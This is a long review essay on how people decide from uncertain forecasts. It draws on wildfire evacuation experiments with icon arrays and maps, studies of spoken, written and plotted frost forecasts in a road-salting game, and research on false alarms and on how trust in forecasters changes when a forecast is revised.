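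Fifty people recruited through Mechanical Turk imagined living in a cabin near a wildfire. They saw 94 forecasts of the chance that the cabin would burn, and chose each time to stay or evacuate. The payoffs were a few cents per decision and matched those in Fygenson and colleagues' wind task, so evacuating was the better choice when the chance of burning was above 35%. The chances ranged from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points, except in four trials at 0% or 100%, so people should have evacuated at 40% and above.

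Each of these chances appeared in ten formats. Two were frequencies, such as "6 in 10" and "60 in 100." The other eight were icon arrays with 10 or 100 icons, drawn as squares or as houses, with the burning icons either grouped together or scattered at random. People evacuated more often with icon arrays than with frequencies when the chances were intermediate, but they made much the same choices with both when the chances were near 10% or 90%.

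The design of the array also affected how often people evacuated. When the icons were in order, people evacuated less often with 100 icons than with 10, perhaps because a large array contains many more safe icons. Scattering the icons raised evacuation in the arrays of 100 but not in the arrays of 10. People decided in about two seconds, which is too little time to count scattered icons. They must have estimated the share of unsafe icons instead, apparently too high.

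In a second experiment, 48 other people saw the arrays of 100 with one or two icons added or removed:

| Icons showing a fire | Arrangement | Share who evacuated |
|---|---|---|
| 38 or 39 | In order | 25% |
| 41 or 42 | In order | 42% |
| 41 or 42 | Scattered | 60% |

The jump at 41 was larger when the icons were scattered than when they stood in rows of ten. The researchers had expected a jump there because the forty-first icon starts a new row, but scattered icons have no rows, so the new row can't be the whole explanation.

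Evacuating was the better choice at every chance in this table, so the extra caution that came with scattered icons improved decisions. At a 41.5% chance, evacuating was worth 1.3 cents more than staying. At 30%, staying was worth 1 cent more, so a format that makes people evacuate more often at both levels improves decisions at 41.5% and worsens them at 30%. Only four of the 98 participants in the two experiments used the same cutoff whatever the format, and only one of them used the optimal cutoff.

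Icons may change people's choices by making the number easier to understand, by making the fire feel more real, or both. In *Too Worried to Judge* (2018), participants found icon arrays easier to understand than frequencies, and the icons had a stronger emotional effect. Participants also rated a 20% and a 33% chance of illness differently when they saw icons, but about the same when they saw frequencies. If icons only improved understanding, people in the wildfire task should have evacuated more often above 35% and less often below it. Matzen and colleagues report more evacuations at intermediate chances and no matching decrease, which fits greater caution better than greater accuracy.

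### Sentences and maps

An earlier wildfire experiment, by Cheong and colleagues in 2016, had the opposite result. Matzen and colleagues, who based their task on it, explain that participants saw how likely their house was to be in the burn zone, either on a map or as a numerical probability. Those who read the number evacuated more often and made the correct decision more often, but under time pressure people did significantly worse with numbers than with maps.

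A map gives a reader more information than an icon array does. Cheong's maps showed zones with a range of probabilities and the house's position inside its zone, which the text did not give. Map readers could therefore decide that a house at the outer edge of a zone was safer than the zone's label suggested, and stay.

Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Transparent Risks* with three experiments on 96, 72 and 80 people, using the same payoffs as before. Each person made 135 decisions, some from a sentence that gave the risk to the house as a range, such as 40–50%, and some from a map on which an X marked the house. The maps and sentences divided the risk into three bands of 30 percentage points, six of 15 or nine of 10. The X stayed in the same place however many bands the map used.

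People can learn a good deal about the house's risk from its position on a map with three wide bands, but with nine narrow bands, the position adds almost nothing to the label. If position explained why people evacuated less with maps, the gap between text and maps should have shrunk as the bands became narrower.

The results supported only part of this account. In all three experiments, people evacuated more often with text than with pictures. When the bands were wide, people were less likely to leave if the house lay near the outer edge of its band, so they did use its position. But the gap between text and pictures was largest with the narrowest bands, where the house's position could hardly help.

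Most of that gap came from one style of map, which used a single color that became more transparent as the risk fell. In the first experiment, the other styles with nine bands led to about as much evacuation as text, except when the chance was 40% to 50%, when text led to more. The second experiment replaced the transparent maps' blue with orange, in case blue seemed wrong for fire, and evacuation stayed low. The third added dark borders around the bands, which increased evacuation slightly but not significantly. Matzen and colleagues could not identify why the transparent maps led to less evacuation. Pale colors may make a risk seem small, and some participants' screens may have made the palest bands hard to see. Cheong and colleagues, who used gray, had found somewhat more evacuation with transparent maps than with maps in several colors.

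The 2024 experiments therefore support the explanation that map readers adjust for the house's location when the bands are wide, and that the way the map shows the risk matters more when the bands are narrow. They are also evidence against the idea that any picture makes people more cautious than text. No experiment has shown the same people both icon arrays and maps, so the explanation for the conflict with the 2023 result relies on comparing separate studies. On the maps, houses closer to the center of the fire also tended to be at higher risk, so some people may have looked only at the distance.

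In the version with three bands (10–40%, 40–70% and 70–100%), people did not make better decisions by considering where the house stood within a band. Evacuating was the right choice everywhere in the middle band, so people who stayed because the house was near the outer edge made a mistake. In the lowest band, staying was right almost everywhere. Position would have helped in a band from 20% to 50%, where people should stay at the outer edge and leave at the inner one.

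Matzen and colleagues suggest that people who read a range act on its upper end. The higher evacuation rate with text in the narrow "40–50%" band is consistent with this, though it comes from a single comparison. Someone who waits for a 50% chance before leaving would evacuate in that band if they used the upper end, but stay if they used the midpoint. The wide bands don't distinguish the two, because the same person would evacuate at "40–70%" and stay at "10–40%" either way.

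### Putting words and numbers together

In a 2020 report, Ripberger and colleagues advise forecasters to give a number wherever they use a word for a probability. For example, "Severe thunderstorms are possible this evening" should become "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% to 30% chance) this evening." If it is especially important that people understand the probability, the number should come first or stand alone, as in "there is a 20% to 30% chance of thunderstorms this evening." Their 2022 article, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, keeps the general conclusion that probabilities help when forecasters present them well.

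The advice about order comes from work by Jenkins and colleagues, which *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarizes. They compared "unlikely," "20% chance," "unlikely (20% chance)" and "20% chance (unlikely)." When "unlikely" came first or stood alone, people tended to associate it with outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. If lows on similar nights ranged from 28 to 40°F, such a reader might give 25°F as an "unlikely" low, although such nights never get that cold. This tendency disappeared when people saw only the number, but most answers were still too low. When the number came before the word, about as many answers were too high as too low.

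Another experiment supports including numbers but not necessarily words. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021) describes a test in which 1,202 people read an intelligence assessment that gave probabilities as words, numerical ranges, or both. Their interpretations matched the official meanings significantly better when they saw ranges, with or without words, than when they saw words alone.

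A range still doesn't tell some readers whether to act. Given a forecast of "20% to 30%," a manager with a threshold of 17% should salt and one with a threshold of 33% should not, but one with a threshold of 25% can't tell. Ripberger and colleagues recommend ranges when a single figure is unavailable or inappropriate, and wider ranges when uncertainty is greater.

When no number is available, the report recommends words that at least rank the chance, such as "low," "medium" or "high." In the Met Office game, however, players who saw "low" for a shift with no chance of rain thought some rain was possible. The report also recommends percentages over frequencies, and "1 in 5" over "20 in 100" if a forecaster uses a frequency. The second recommendation is debatable, because in the study of pregnant women the shorter form raised perceived risk without improving understanding.

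The report recommends icon arrays mainly for teaching people what probabilities mean, and warns that they may not be appropriate just before or during a dangerous event. It does not identify a best type of picture for forecasts in general.

The evidence behind the advice on words is weaker than the evidence for giving probabilities. Ripberger and colleagues rated the 327 studies in their review, and those on words and phrases generally scored low for validity, which included their relevance to weather. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (Craig, 2025), a review of earlier reviews of risk communication, found that most of them concerned health and that North American and European studies dominated. A patient reading about a side effect usually makes one decision with a doctor's help, while a road manager may act on similar forecasts all winter and learn what a particular forecaster means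 by "possible."

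## What changes when the forecast is heard?

Many people hear the weather forecast on a car radio or from a voice assistant, and people with poor eyesight may only be able to get it by listening. Earlier research on the speed, pitch and pauses of speech mostly examined whether a speaker sounded confident. Stokes and colleagues ran two experiments on what people do when they learn that a road might freeze, comparing speech with text and plots. *Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) reports a third experiment that used more voices.

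### The salting game with three kinds of forecast

Participants in all three experiments played the twelve-night salting game with the 33% threshold. In the follow-up, and apparently in the earlier experiments whose design it copied, they never found out whether the road had frozen, so they could not learn from experience as Joslyn and LeClerc's students could.

The 109 people in Experiment 1 came from Prolific, an online panel. Some saw a density plot or a dotplot with twenty dots. Others read a paragraph with the most likely low, the 50% range and the full range, and a third group heard a synthetic voice read it. Text and speech each came in a plain and a hedged version, and the hedged recordings also had the pauses and the slower, lower delivery. The first paper gives the speeds as 65% of normal for numbers and 70% for hedges. These are probably swapped, because the follow-up's code slows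 "might" to 65% and "thirty four" to 70%.

Experiment 2 had 396 participants and five versions of each kind of forecast, from very plain to very vague. The vaguest text replaced "is" with "could potentially hover somewhere around" and put the hedges in italics. The vaguest speech added a rising tone, as in a question. The new plots included a density plot that faded gradually and another that looked hand-sketched.

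The follow-up had 218 participants, all in the United States. Some saw only a density plot. Others read the hedged paragraph or heard one of six synthetic voices read it. These groups also saw the density curve, but without its temperature axis, so they had to get the temperatures from the words. If the eight groups were about equal in size, each had only about 27 people.

### Did listeners take more risk?

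In Experiment 1, the odds of salting were 2.7 to 7.6 times as high for people who saw a plot as for people who heard the forecast, and listeners made more risky decisions. Text readers fell in between, and the difference between text and speech narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Most decisions followed the cost-loss rule with every format. The labels on a chart by Stokes and colleagues range from 88% to 94% and appear to give the shares of such decisions. If so, the best and worst labeled groups differed by about six percentage points.

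Crossover temperatures show more clearly how far people leaned toward risk. The table gives each crossover's difference from the optimum and the chance of freezing at the crossover, calculated for a forecast with an SD of 1°F. Someone following the rule exactly would have a difference of zero and switch at a 33% chance.

| Forecast | Experiment 1: difference | Experiment 1: chance at crossover | Experiment 2: difference | Experiment 2: chance at crossover |
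|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | −0.52°F | 53% | +0.05°F | 31% |
| Hedged speech, slowed and lowered | −0.40°F | 49% | +0.09°F | 30% |
| Plain text | −0.15°F | 39% | +0.28°F | 24% |
| Hedged text | −0.04°F | 35% | +0.38°F | 21% |
| Dotplot | +0.03°F | 32% | −0.02°F | 34% |

Listeners in Experiment 1 did not pay for salt until the chance of ice was about 50%. In Experiment 2, people who heard the same kinds of recording switched at about 30%, very close to the optimum. This time the people who read text were furthest from the optimum, and they salted too readily. Speech did not lead to significantly more risky decisions than text or plots (p = 0.136). This comparison used only the part of the larger data set that covered versions from Experiment 1. It cannot rule out a small effect, but it does not support one as large as Experiment 1 suggested.

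The two experiments used different people and different nights, and either could explain the change. In the published version, Stokes and colleagues describe the change in two contradictory ways. They first call the choices in Experiment 2 riskier than those in Experiment 1, because almost all the crossover differences were positive, and later call them more conservative. The later description is correct, since a positive difference means that people started salting at a higher temperature than they needed to.

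In the follow-up, listeners again made more risky decisions than expected if format made no difference, and they also made more cautious ones. These errors partly canceled out in the average. The crossover for speech was 0.10°F from the optimum, compared with 0.17°F for text and 0.38°F for the plot, though the differences between these crossovers were not significant. A listener who salts at a 20% chance of ice and leaves the road bare at 50% makes one mistake of each kind, but has no clear tendency toward risk or caution. Stokes and colleagues emphasize the increase in risky decisions, but their results could be described at least as well by saying that speech made people's choices less consistent.

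The researchers compared the formats with a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts of rational, risky and cautious decisions depart from those expected if format had no effect. Both papers report a chi-square value of 30.1 for the main comparison, although they describe different experiments. The follow-up pairs it with a p-value of 0.003, but with three formats and three kinds of decision, 30.1 would give a p-value of about 0.000005. A p-value of 0.003 requires a chi-square value of about 16. The follow-up also reports how far each group's counts departed from expectation, and these figures imply a total of about 15 or 16 if the groups were equal in size. The p-value is therefore probably right, and the 30.1 may have been carried over from the first paper by mistake.

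More seriously, the test in both papers treats every decision as separate evidence, although each person made twelve. A few unusually bold listeners could produce dozens of risky decisions, and the test would count them as if dozens of people had each made one. The models used for crossover temperatures avoid this problem by allowing for differences between people. In those models, the difference between speech and plots was significant in Experiment 1, but not in Experiment 2 or the follow-up. The evidence that speech leads people to take more risks therefore comes mainly from one experiment with 109 participants.

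### Confidence and trust

After each decision, participants estimated the chance that they had chosen correctly, from 50% to 100%. At the end, they rated how clear, accurate and useful the forecasts were, and the researchers averaged these answers into a trust score.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in decisions | Text below plots | Text below speech | Text below speech |
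| Trust in the forecast | Speech above text and plots | Speech above plots | No significant difference |

People who read the forecast as text were significantly less confident than at least one other group in every experiment. In Experiment 1, they decided about as well as people who saw plots, but their confidence was 7% to 15% lower. In the follow-up, their confidence averaged 82.4, compared with 85.5 for listeners. Readers and listeners received identical words, so the difference cannot be due to the information itself. Stokes and colleagues point out that reading may lower confidence or listening may raise it, and their results do not show which.

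The question about confidence is also ambiguous. Salting at a 40% chance of ice is the better choice but usually proves unnecessary, so a participant who takes "correct" to mean "the choice that turns out well" could reasonably give a low rating after a good decision. Higher confidence therefore does not always indicate better understanding.

In Experiment 1, listeners' trust ratings were 6% to 14% higher than those of people who saw plots and 9% to 17% higher than those of people who read text. This surprised the researchers, who had predicted that people would trust plots most and speech least. Listeners again gave higher trust ratings than people who saw plots in Experiment 2 (p = 0.043).

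In the follow-up, average trust was 6.7 out of 10 for speech, 6.3 for text and 6.1 for the plot. Trust in speech was therefore about 10% higher than trust in the plot, which is in the middle of the range from Experiment 1. Stokes and colleagues treat the result as a failure to repeat the earlier finding and suggest that adding a plot to the speech may have changed how people saw it. But with perhaps 27 people in the plot group, the follow-up could easily have missed a real 10% difference, so it only slightly weakens the case for a trust advantage.

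Removing the axis makes the comparison harder to interpret. In written comments, 27 participants objected to the missing axis, and 23 disliked the voice they heard. Showing a complete plot beside the recording might have raised trust, but listeners could then have read the temperatures from the plot and ignored the speech.

### Hedges, blur and tone of voice

Making a forecast sound or look vaguer had little effect on decisions in Experiment 2. It did not significantly change people's crossover temperatures or their confidence, whether the forecast was speech, text or a plot. But participants in the pilot studies had noticed the cues. They ranked text with more hedges, and plots with faded or sketchy shapes, as vaguer. In speech, a question-like tone was the most obvious sign of vagueness, followed by pauses. Changes in average pitch were so subtle that 55% of people in the first pilot did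 not distinguish a normal voice from one raised or lowered by 10%.

Four of the spoken versions allow a closer look, because they combine two kinds of wording with two ways of speaking:

| Wording | Normal delivery | Pauses, with numbers and key words slowed and lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | +0.05°F | +0.03°F |
| Hedged | −0.01°F | +0.09°F |

The figures are again differences from the optimal crossover. Neither the hedges nor the delivery shifted people's choices in a consistent direction, and the largest gap in the table is a tenth of a degree. Adding a question-like tone to the hedged and slowed version raised the difference only to +0.11°F.

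The hedges probably mattered so little because every version of the forecast gave the same temperatures and the same 50% range. "Might be around 32°F" adds little for someone who is about to learn how far the temperature could vary. A hedge such as "possible" can change a decision when it is the only guide to the probability, as in the avalanche forecasts that Scottish users interpreted so differently.

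A few results point the other way. People decided more cautiously with the faded density plot than with the dotplot (p = 0.044), but caution did not rise steadily as plots became vaguer. Stokes and colleagues also pooled all three formats to compare the plain and vague versions used in both experiments. The vaguer versions led to more caution in Experiment 2 (p = 0.027) but not in Experiment 1. With so many comparisons, one or two results like these would arise by chance fairly often. Among the text forecasts, people trusted the plainest most and the heavily hedged one with italics least, but trust did not fall steadily as the number of hedges grew.

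Sounds can also signal uncertainty without words. *Supplemental materials* (Vriend, Hägele and Weiskopf, 2025) provides data from two user studies of how intuitively pairs of sounds and images convey uncertainty. A sound that people easily recognize as a sign of uncertainty could be a useful warning, but a road manager would still need to know whether the chance of ice was 20% or 40%.

### Does it matter who is speaking?

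The first paper used a single synthetic voice, so its results might have depended on that voice. For the follow-up, Stokes and colleagues chose three women's and three men's voices from Microsoft's speech service, with a high, a medium and a low pitch for each gender. Earlier studies had found that listeners consider men's voices and low voices more authoritative, and fast speech more credible. The researchers therefore expected these qualities to lead to better decisions, more confidence and more trust.

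None of these predictions held. The speaker's gender, pitch and speed made no significant difference to the quality of decisions or to trust. Contrary to the prediction, higher pitch made listeners more confident, by about 2 points for each standard deviation above the average for the speaker's gender.

With only six voices, which also differed in other ways, it is hard to tell whether pitch was responsible. Stokes and colleagues note that the voices rated most confident pronounced a "t" between vowels crisply, while those rated least confident pronounced it more like a quick "d," as many Americans do. Some of the low voices also had a slight creak, which listeners tend to dislike. A stronger test would vary only the pitch of the same voice.

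An exploratory study with another 90 people tested British, Indian and Kenyan accents. Decisions followed much the same pattern as in the main experiment, but people gave lower trust ratings to forecasts in Indian and Kenyan accents than in American and British accents. The researchers did not test these differences for significance. A real effect is plausible, because other studies have found that listeners judge speakers with nonstandard accents less favorably. But each accent used a different synthetic voice, so listeners may have disliked the voice instead of the accent.

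### Memory, emphasis and company

If speech does make decisions worse, the simplest explanation is that people forget the numbers. The spoken paragraph contains five temperatures and a percentage, and in the follow-up it lasted about 30 seconds. Listeners could replay the clip, but they played it only once on 72% of trials in Experiment 1, 79% in Experiment 2 and 69% in the follow-up. Only 12 people in the follow-up wrote the numbers down.

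Forgetting should produce mistakes in both directions, because a misremembered temperature can be too high or too low. Listeners in the follow-up made both kinds of mistake. Forgetting explains Experiment 1 less well, because listeners there leaned clearly toward risk. It explains Experiment 2 poorly, because participants there replayed the clip least often, yet the listeners' average crossover was very close to the optimum.

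The exclusions in Experiment 2 may also have removed more listeners than readers. The researchers recruited 150 people for each format and excluded those who gave irrelevant answers or put the chance of a temperature outside the forecast range above 50%. This left 128 listeners, 132 readers and 136 people who saw plots. Someone who had forgotten the range would be more likely to fail the check, so the exclusions may have removed some of those who remembered the forecast worst. The difference in group sizes is too small to account for the whole change from Experiment 1.

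Stokes and colleagues also suggest that speech may emphasize some parts of a forecast more than text does. If the voice made the most likely low stand out, listeners might have treated it as the whole forecast, which would make salt seem unnecessary on a night with a stated low of 33 or 34°F. The deliberate slowing cannot be the cause, because listeners in Experiment 1 took as much risk with the plain recording, and the altered delivery made no consistent difference in Experiment 2. Any emphasis would have to come from the normal rhythm of speech or the order of the sentences. The most likely low always came first, so moving it to the end would be an easy test of this idea.

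A voice can also make people feel that someone is talking to them, which might explain why listeners trusted the forecast more. The results do not support the idea that this trust made them careless. In Experiment 2, listeners trusted the forecasts more than people who saw plots did, but they did not take significantly more risk. In the follow-up, listeners made more risky decisions without a significant increase in trust. Trust also should not encourage risk on every night, since a person who fully trusts a most likely low of 30°F has good reason to salt.

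### The number that the forecast left out

Because the text and speech forecasts never gave the chance of freezing, participants had to work it out from the other figures. Take a night with a mean of 32.4°F and an SD of 1°F, close to the point where the better choice changes. The forecast would contain roughly these figures:

| Part of the forecast | Value |
|---|---|
| Most likely low, rounded | 32°F |
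| 50% range, to one decimal place | 31.7 to 33.1°F |
| Full range, rounded | 30 to 35°F |

About a quarter of the probability lies below the 50% range, and the listener then has to add the chance of a low between 31.7 and 32°F. This stretch covers 0.3 of the 1.4 degrees in the range, and spreading the 50% evenly over the range gives it about 11%:

25% + (0.3/1.4) × 50% ≈ 36%.

The exact answer is about 34%, just above the 33% threshold, so the manager should salt. Very few people are likely to do this calculation in their heads while listening to the next sentence of a recording.

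Rounding could make it impossible to work out the right choice from the 50% range. Stokes and colleagues state that they rounded the most likely, lowest and highest temperatures, but do not say whether they rounded the 50% range. In whole degrees, the range for this night would be 32 to 33°F. A careful listener would infer about a 25% chance of a temperature below 32°F and wrongly leave the road unsalted. The same rounded range would describe any forecast mean from about 32.2 to 32.8°F, and the true chance of freezing falls from 43% to 20% as the mean rises between those values.

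Rounding the most likely low, by contrast, made the task much easier. The stated low was 32°F or less whenever the mean was below 32.5°F, and the optimal switching temperatures in the first paper's Experiment 1 ranged from 32.3 to 32.6°F. Someone who ignored every other number and salted whenever the stated low was 32°F or less would have been right almost every time. People who saw a plot didn't have this help, and if they had salted only when the peak was at or below 32°F, they would have waited for a 50% chance of freezing.

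Good decisions with text or speech are therefore weak evidence that people understood the uncertainty, for the same reason as in Fygenson and colleagues' wind task, where the 50% band happened to suit the payoffs. The listeners' mistakes in Experiment 1 may also have come from how they applied this simple rule. Their crossovers were close to 32.0°F, about half a degree lower than the rule would produce, which could happen if half of them salted when they heard "32" and the other half waited for "31." The instructions told them to salt at or below 32°F, but some may have thought that freezing happens only below it. Comparing the formats on nights with a stated low of exactly 32°F would show whether this explains the result.

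Both the written and the spoken forecast left out the probability of freezing, so that omission alone cannot explain why listeners did worse than readers. It may have affected listeners more, because a reader can look back at the range and estimate the chance of ice, while a listener who has forgotten the range must rely on the most likely low. If so, stating the chance of freezing should help listeners more than readers, but none of the three experiments tested a forecast that stated it.

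*Mixing Modes* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that people want this figure. Twenty graduate students and technology workers were shown two prototypes that combined a narrated forecast with text and an animated plot. In one prototype, pointing at the plot showed the chance of that temperature or a lower one, and thirteen participants said they relied mainly on this information to decide. Pointing at a number in the text gave the chance of exactly that temperature, which nine participants found redundant and of little use in deciding. The study was small, and because it set no price on salt or ice, it shows what people found useful but not whether they chose well.

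Participants in the same study mostly used the speech as a supplement to the plot. Some said the narration helped them understand how to read the plot, while others found the mixture of sound, text and animation overwhelming. A driver listening to the radio cannot see a plot, so a spoken forecast would have to include the probability itself.

Stokes and colleagues asked participants in the first two experiments to estimate the chance of freezing each night, but the paper does not report their answers. These estimates could show whether listeners misjudged the chance of ice or waited for too high a probability before acting, as many people did in Qin's experiments and the national survey. Hearing the correct figure should help listeners who misjudged the chance, but hearing "a 34% chance of freezing" could discourage some of those who wait for a higher probability from salting.

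## Do people trust the forecasts that serve them best?

In two of Stokes and colleagues' experiments, people trusted spoken forecasts more than plots, although speech did not help them decide better. The trust score averaged ratings for clarity, accuracy and usefulness, so it can rise even when people don't believe the forecast more. A forecast rated 9 for clarity and 5 for the other two qualities scores 6.3, the same as one rated 5 for clarity and 7 for the others. The accuracy rating is also hard to interpret, because participants without feedback could judge only whether the forecast seemed accurate.

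People can rate a clear forecast highly and still make bad decisions with it. A percentage is easy to read, but a manager who waits for too high a chance of ice will salt too rarely. A single temperature is even easier to read, but it leaves out the chance of freezing.

Other researchers ask about trust directly. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) asked students how much they trusted a snow forecast "to help you make your decision," from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely). This wording focuses people on the quality of the information. Psychologists call trust based on that quality calculative trust, and distinguish it from relational trust, which depends on the forecaster's intentions. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) describes a similar division between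 trust in competence and trust in motives.

A forecaster who admits uncertainty could seem more honest but less competent, and a single trust rating would hide the difference. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier research by Johnson and Slovic found signs of this. Admitting uncertainty made an agency seem honest, but did not seem to offset people's doubts about its competence.

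In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) therefore asked participants separately about a number and about the people who produced it. They measured trust in the number by averaging ratings of how reliable, accurate and trustworthy it seemed. Participants rated all three so similarly that they may not have distinguished between them.

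A person can trust a forecast and still be unsure what to do. Su, Burgeno and Joslyn measured both trust and confidence in the decision in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*. They showed 349 students two forecasters' predictions of the next day's snowfall and asked whether to close schools. Students were told to close them if they expected six inches or more. Their confidence in their decisions averaged 3.27 out of 6 when the forecasters agreed, and 2.93 when one predicted less than six inches and the other predicted more. Trust fell about half as much, from 3.11 to 2.95. The disagreement made the choice harder but gave students little reason to doubt either forecaster in particular.

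### False alarms

Joslyn and LeClerc's students may have disregarded advice about salting partly because it produced so many false alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested whether fewer false alarms would help. LeClerc's dissertation gives the results in more detail.

The 354 students in the analysis each decided whether to apply salt on 60 nights. Salt cost $1,000 and an unsalted freeze cost $5,000, so the action threshold was 20%. For some students, a computer advised salting whenever the chance of freezing was at least 10%. For others, the cutoff was 20%, 30% or 40%. Higher cutoffs meant fewer false alarms but more freezes without a warning. Some students at each cutoff also saw the chance of freezing. A control group saw only the forecast temperature.

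| Computer advised salt from | Expected cost per night: advice only | With probability | Trust: advice only | With probability | Compliance: advice only | With probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,084 | $1,028 | 2.29 | 2.38 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | $1,050 | $991 | 2.42 | 2.83 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | $1,033 | $994 | 2.69 | 2.77 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | $1,042 | $997 | 2.57 | 2.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

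A compliance score of 1.00 means that students' choices matched the advice only as often as those of the control group, which never saw the advice. The control group's choices had an expected cost of $1,084 a night, and its average trust rating was 2.37 out of 6.

Adding a probability helped more than reducing false alarms. When the advice used the correct 20% threshold, the probability lowered the expected cost by $59 a night and significantly increased compliance. It also raised trust by 0.41 points, which was not quite significant (p = 0.09), although the increase across all four levels was significant. Reducing false alarms by raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on cost, trust or compliance.

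However, this was a weak test of whether fewer false alarms increase trust. Raising the threshold for advising salt from a 20% to a 30% chance of freezing lowered the share of unnecessary recommendations only from 64% to 60%, which few students would have noticed. The chance of freezing never exceeded 51% in these forecasts, so even advice limited to the riskiest nights would have been wrong about half the time. A better forecasting system that cut the share to 20% might increase trust far more.

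Students followed the computer's advice less and made worse decisions when it recommended salting at probabilities of 10% or more, which raised the share of unnecessary recommendations to 68%. In Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn call false alarms a possible "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings. They also conclude that very low false-alarm rates harm decisions, but the evidence for this is thin. Averaged over both formats, the expected cost was $1,019 a night when the advice to salt began at 20%, $1,012 at 30% and $1,020 at 40%.

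Six of the nine groups, including the control group, would have done better to salt every night for $1,000. LeClerc excluded students who did this because it guaranteed them a cash prize in some conditions.

In the previous experiment, everyone who saw a probability also received advice. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) tested probabilities and advice, separately and together, on 240 students. In each of 100 rounds, players either paid a fixed price for protection or risked losing 100 tokens. They knew that the chance of a loss would average 50%. Players who had to pay 75 tokens for protection should therefore have taken the risk unless a forecast put the chance of a loss above 75%.

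Advice was better than a probability at keeping players to the choice that was usually best, but a probability was better at getting them to depart from it when they should. False alarms weakened the effect of advice more than that of probabilities. Players who saw both got most of the benefits of each, which is stronger evidence for adding advice to a probability than the salting experiments provide.

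### When the forecast changes

Forecasters also worry about losing trust when they revise a forecast. Burgeno describes a storm that threatened western Washington in October 2016. On Wednesday, forecasters warned of extraordinary winds for Saturday. After new model runs, such winds looked much less likely, but the forecasters did not downgrade the public warning. Saturday was windy, but not extraordinarily so, and critics across the country attacked the forecast as exaggerated.

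Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, compared how much changing a forecast damages trust with how much getting it wrong does. In three experiments, 683 students saw Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts of Wednesday's snow and advised schools whether to close. Tuesday's forecast differed from Monday's in half of the trials analyzed, and was wrong by two inches in half. Students rated their trust before and after learning how much snow had fallen.

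| Experiment | Trust lost when Tuesday's forecast was wrong | Trust lost when the forecast changed | Trust when it changed and was right | Trust when it stayed the same and was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

Forecast errors reduced trust more than forecast changes did in every experiment, but the difference was smallest in the third. Every change in that experiment crossed six inches, the point at which students should advise the school to close, compared with only half of the changes in the first two. A change from 4 to 6 inches reverses that advice, but a change from 3 to 5 inches does not, so students may have objected mainly to the reversal.

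The last two columns come closest to the choice a forecaster faces, which is to update the forecast and be right or leave it alone and be wrong. Students trusted the updated forecast more by 0.29, 0.19 and 0.10 points in the three experiments, though the last difference was not significant. These trials used the same snow totals in all three experiments, so it is reasonable to combine them, which gives an average advantage of about 0.22 points on a six-point scale. That supports updating, but the advantage is smaller than the windstorm story might suggest.

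Changes in the forecast also gave students useful information. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was 4 inches, students closed the school 23% of the time if Monday's forecast had been different, but only 9% of the time if it had been the same. Half of these 4-inch forecasts were followed by 6 inches of snow, so their caution made sense, because staying open lost an average of three points and closing lost two.

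### What the probability repaired

In their 2023 experiment, Burgeno and Joslyn used lightly edited forecasts of a real snowstorm in the eastern United States, with larger and more varied errors. The 398 students in the analysis each made 130 decisions. The payoffs were the same as before, so students should have closed schools when the chance of six inches or more of snow was above 33%. All of them saw the expected snowfall, and half also saw the chance of six inches or more.

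Errors again reduced trust, with each additional inch of error raising the odds of a lower trust rating by 15%. This time, however, students put slightly more trust in forecasts that had changed between Monday and Tuesday, and each inch of change lowered those odds by about 7%. This may be because the outcome confirmed the trend. Most of the changes were upward, and in 72% of those cases even more snow fell than Tuesday's forecast had predicted.

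Errors reduced trust less when students saw a probability. Each inch of error raised the odds of a lower rating by 13% for students who saw one and by 17% for those who did not. A four-inch error would raise the odds by 63% and 87% respectively, so the probability removed roughly a quarter of the effect. Average trust after the outcome was 3.99 with a probability and 3.82 without. The difference was at least as large before students learned the outcome, which suggests that they valued the probability for itself and not only as an excuse for a wrong forecast.

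Students who saw a probability also made better decisions. Their odds of closing a school were 44 times as high above the 33% threshold as below it, compared with 23 times for the other students. But the average saving was only about 0.04 to 0.06 points per decision, or 16 to 24 cents over the whole game.

The paper reports average losses of 1.43 and 1.47 points compared with the best choice, but these figures are probably mislabeled. A student who chose wrongly every time would have lost about 1.8 points a decision by that measure, and these students mostly chose well. The figures look more like the average total loss expected per decision, which would have been about 1.35 points for someone who always chose correctly. If so, both groups had little room to improve.

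Adding a probability to a forecast may not increase trust if the probability is unreliable. In the first of the 2020 experiments, half of the students saw chances of heavy snow between 30% and 60%, but heavy snow fell half the time whatever the forecast. Burgeno and Joslyn found that the probabilities had no significant effect on trust, and suggest that their unreliability may be why.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

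A forecaster can admit uncertainty with a number or with a vague warning that the forecast may be wrong, and the two have different effects. In the first experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower.

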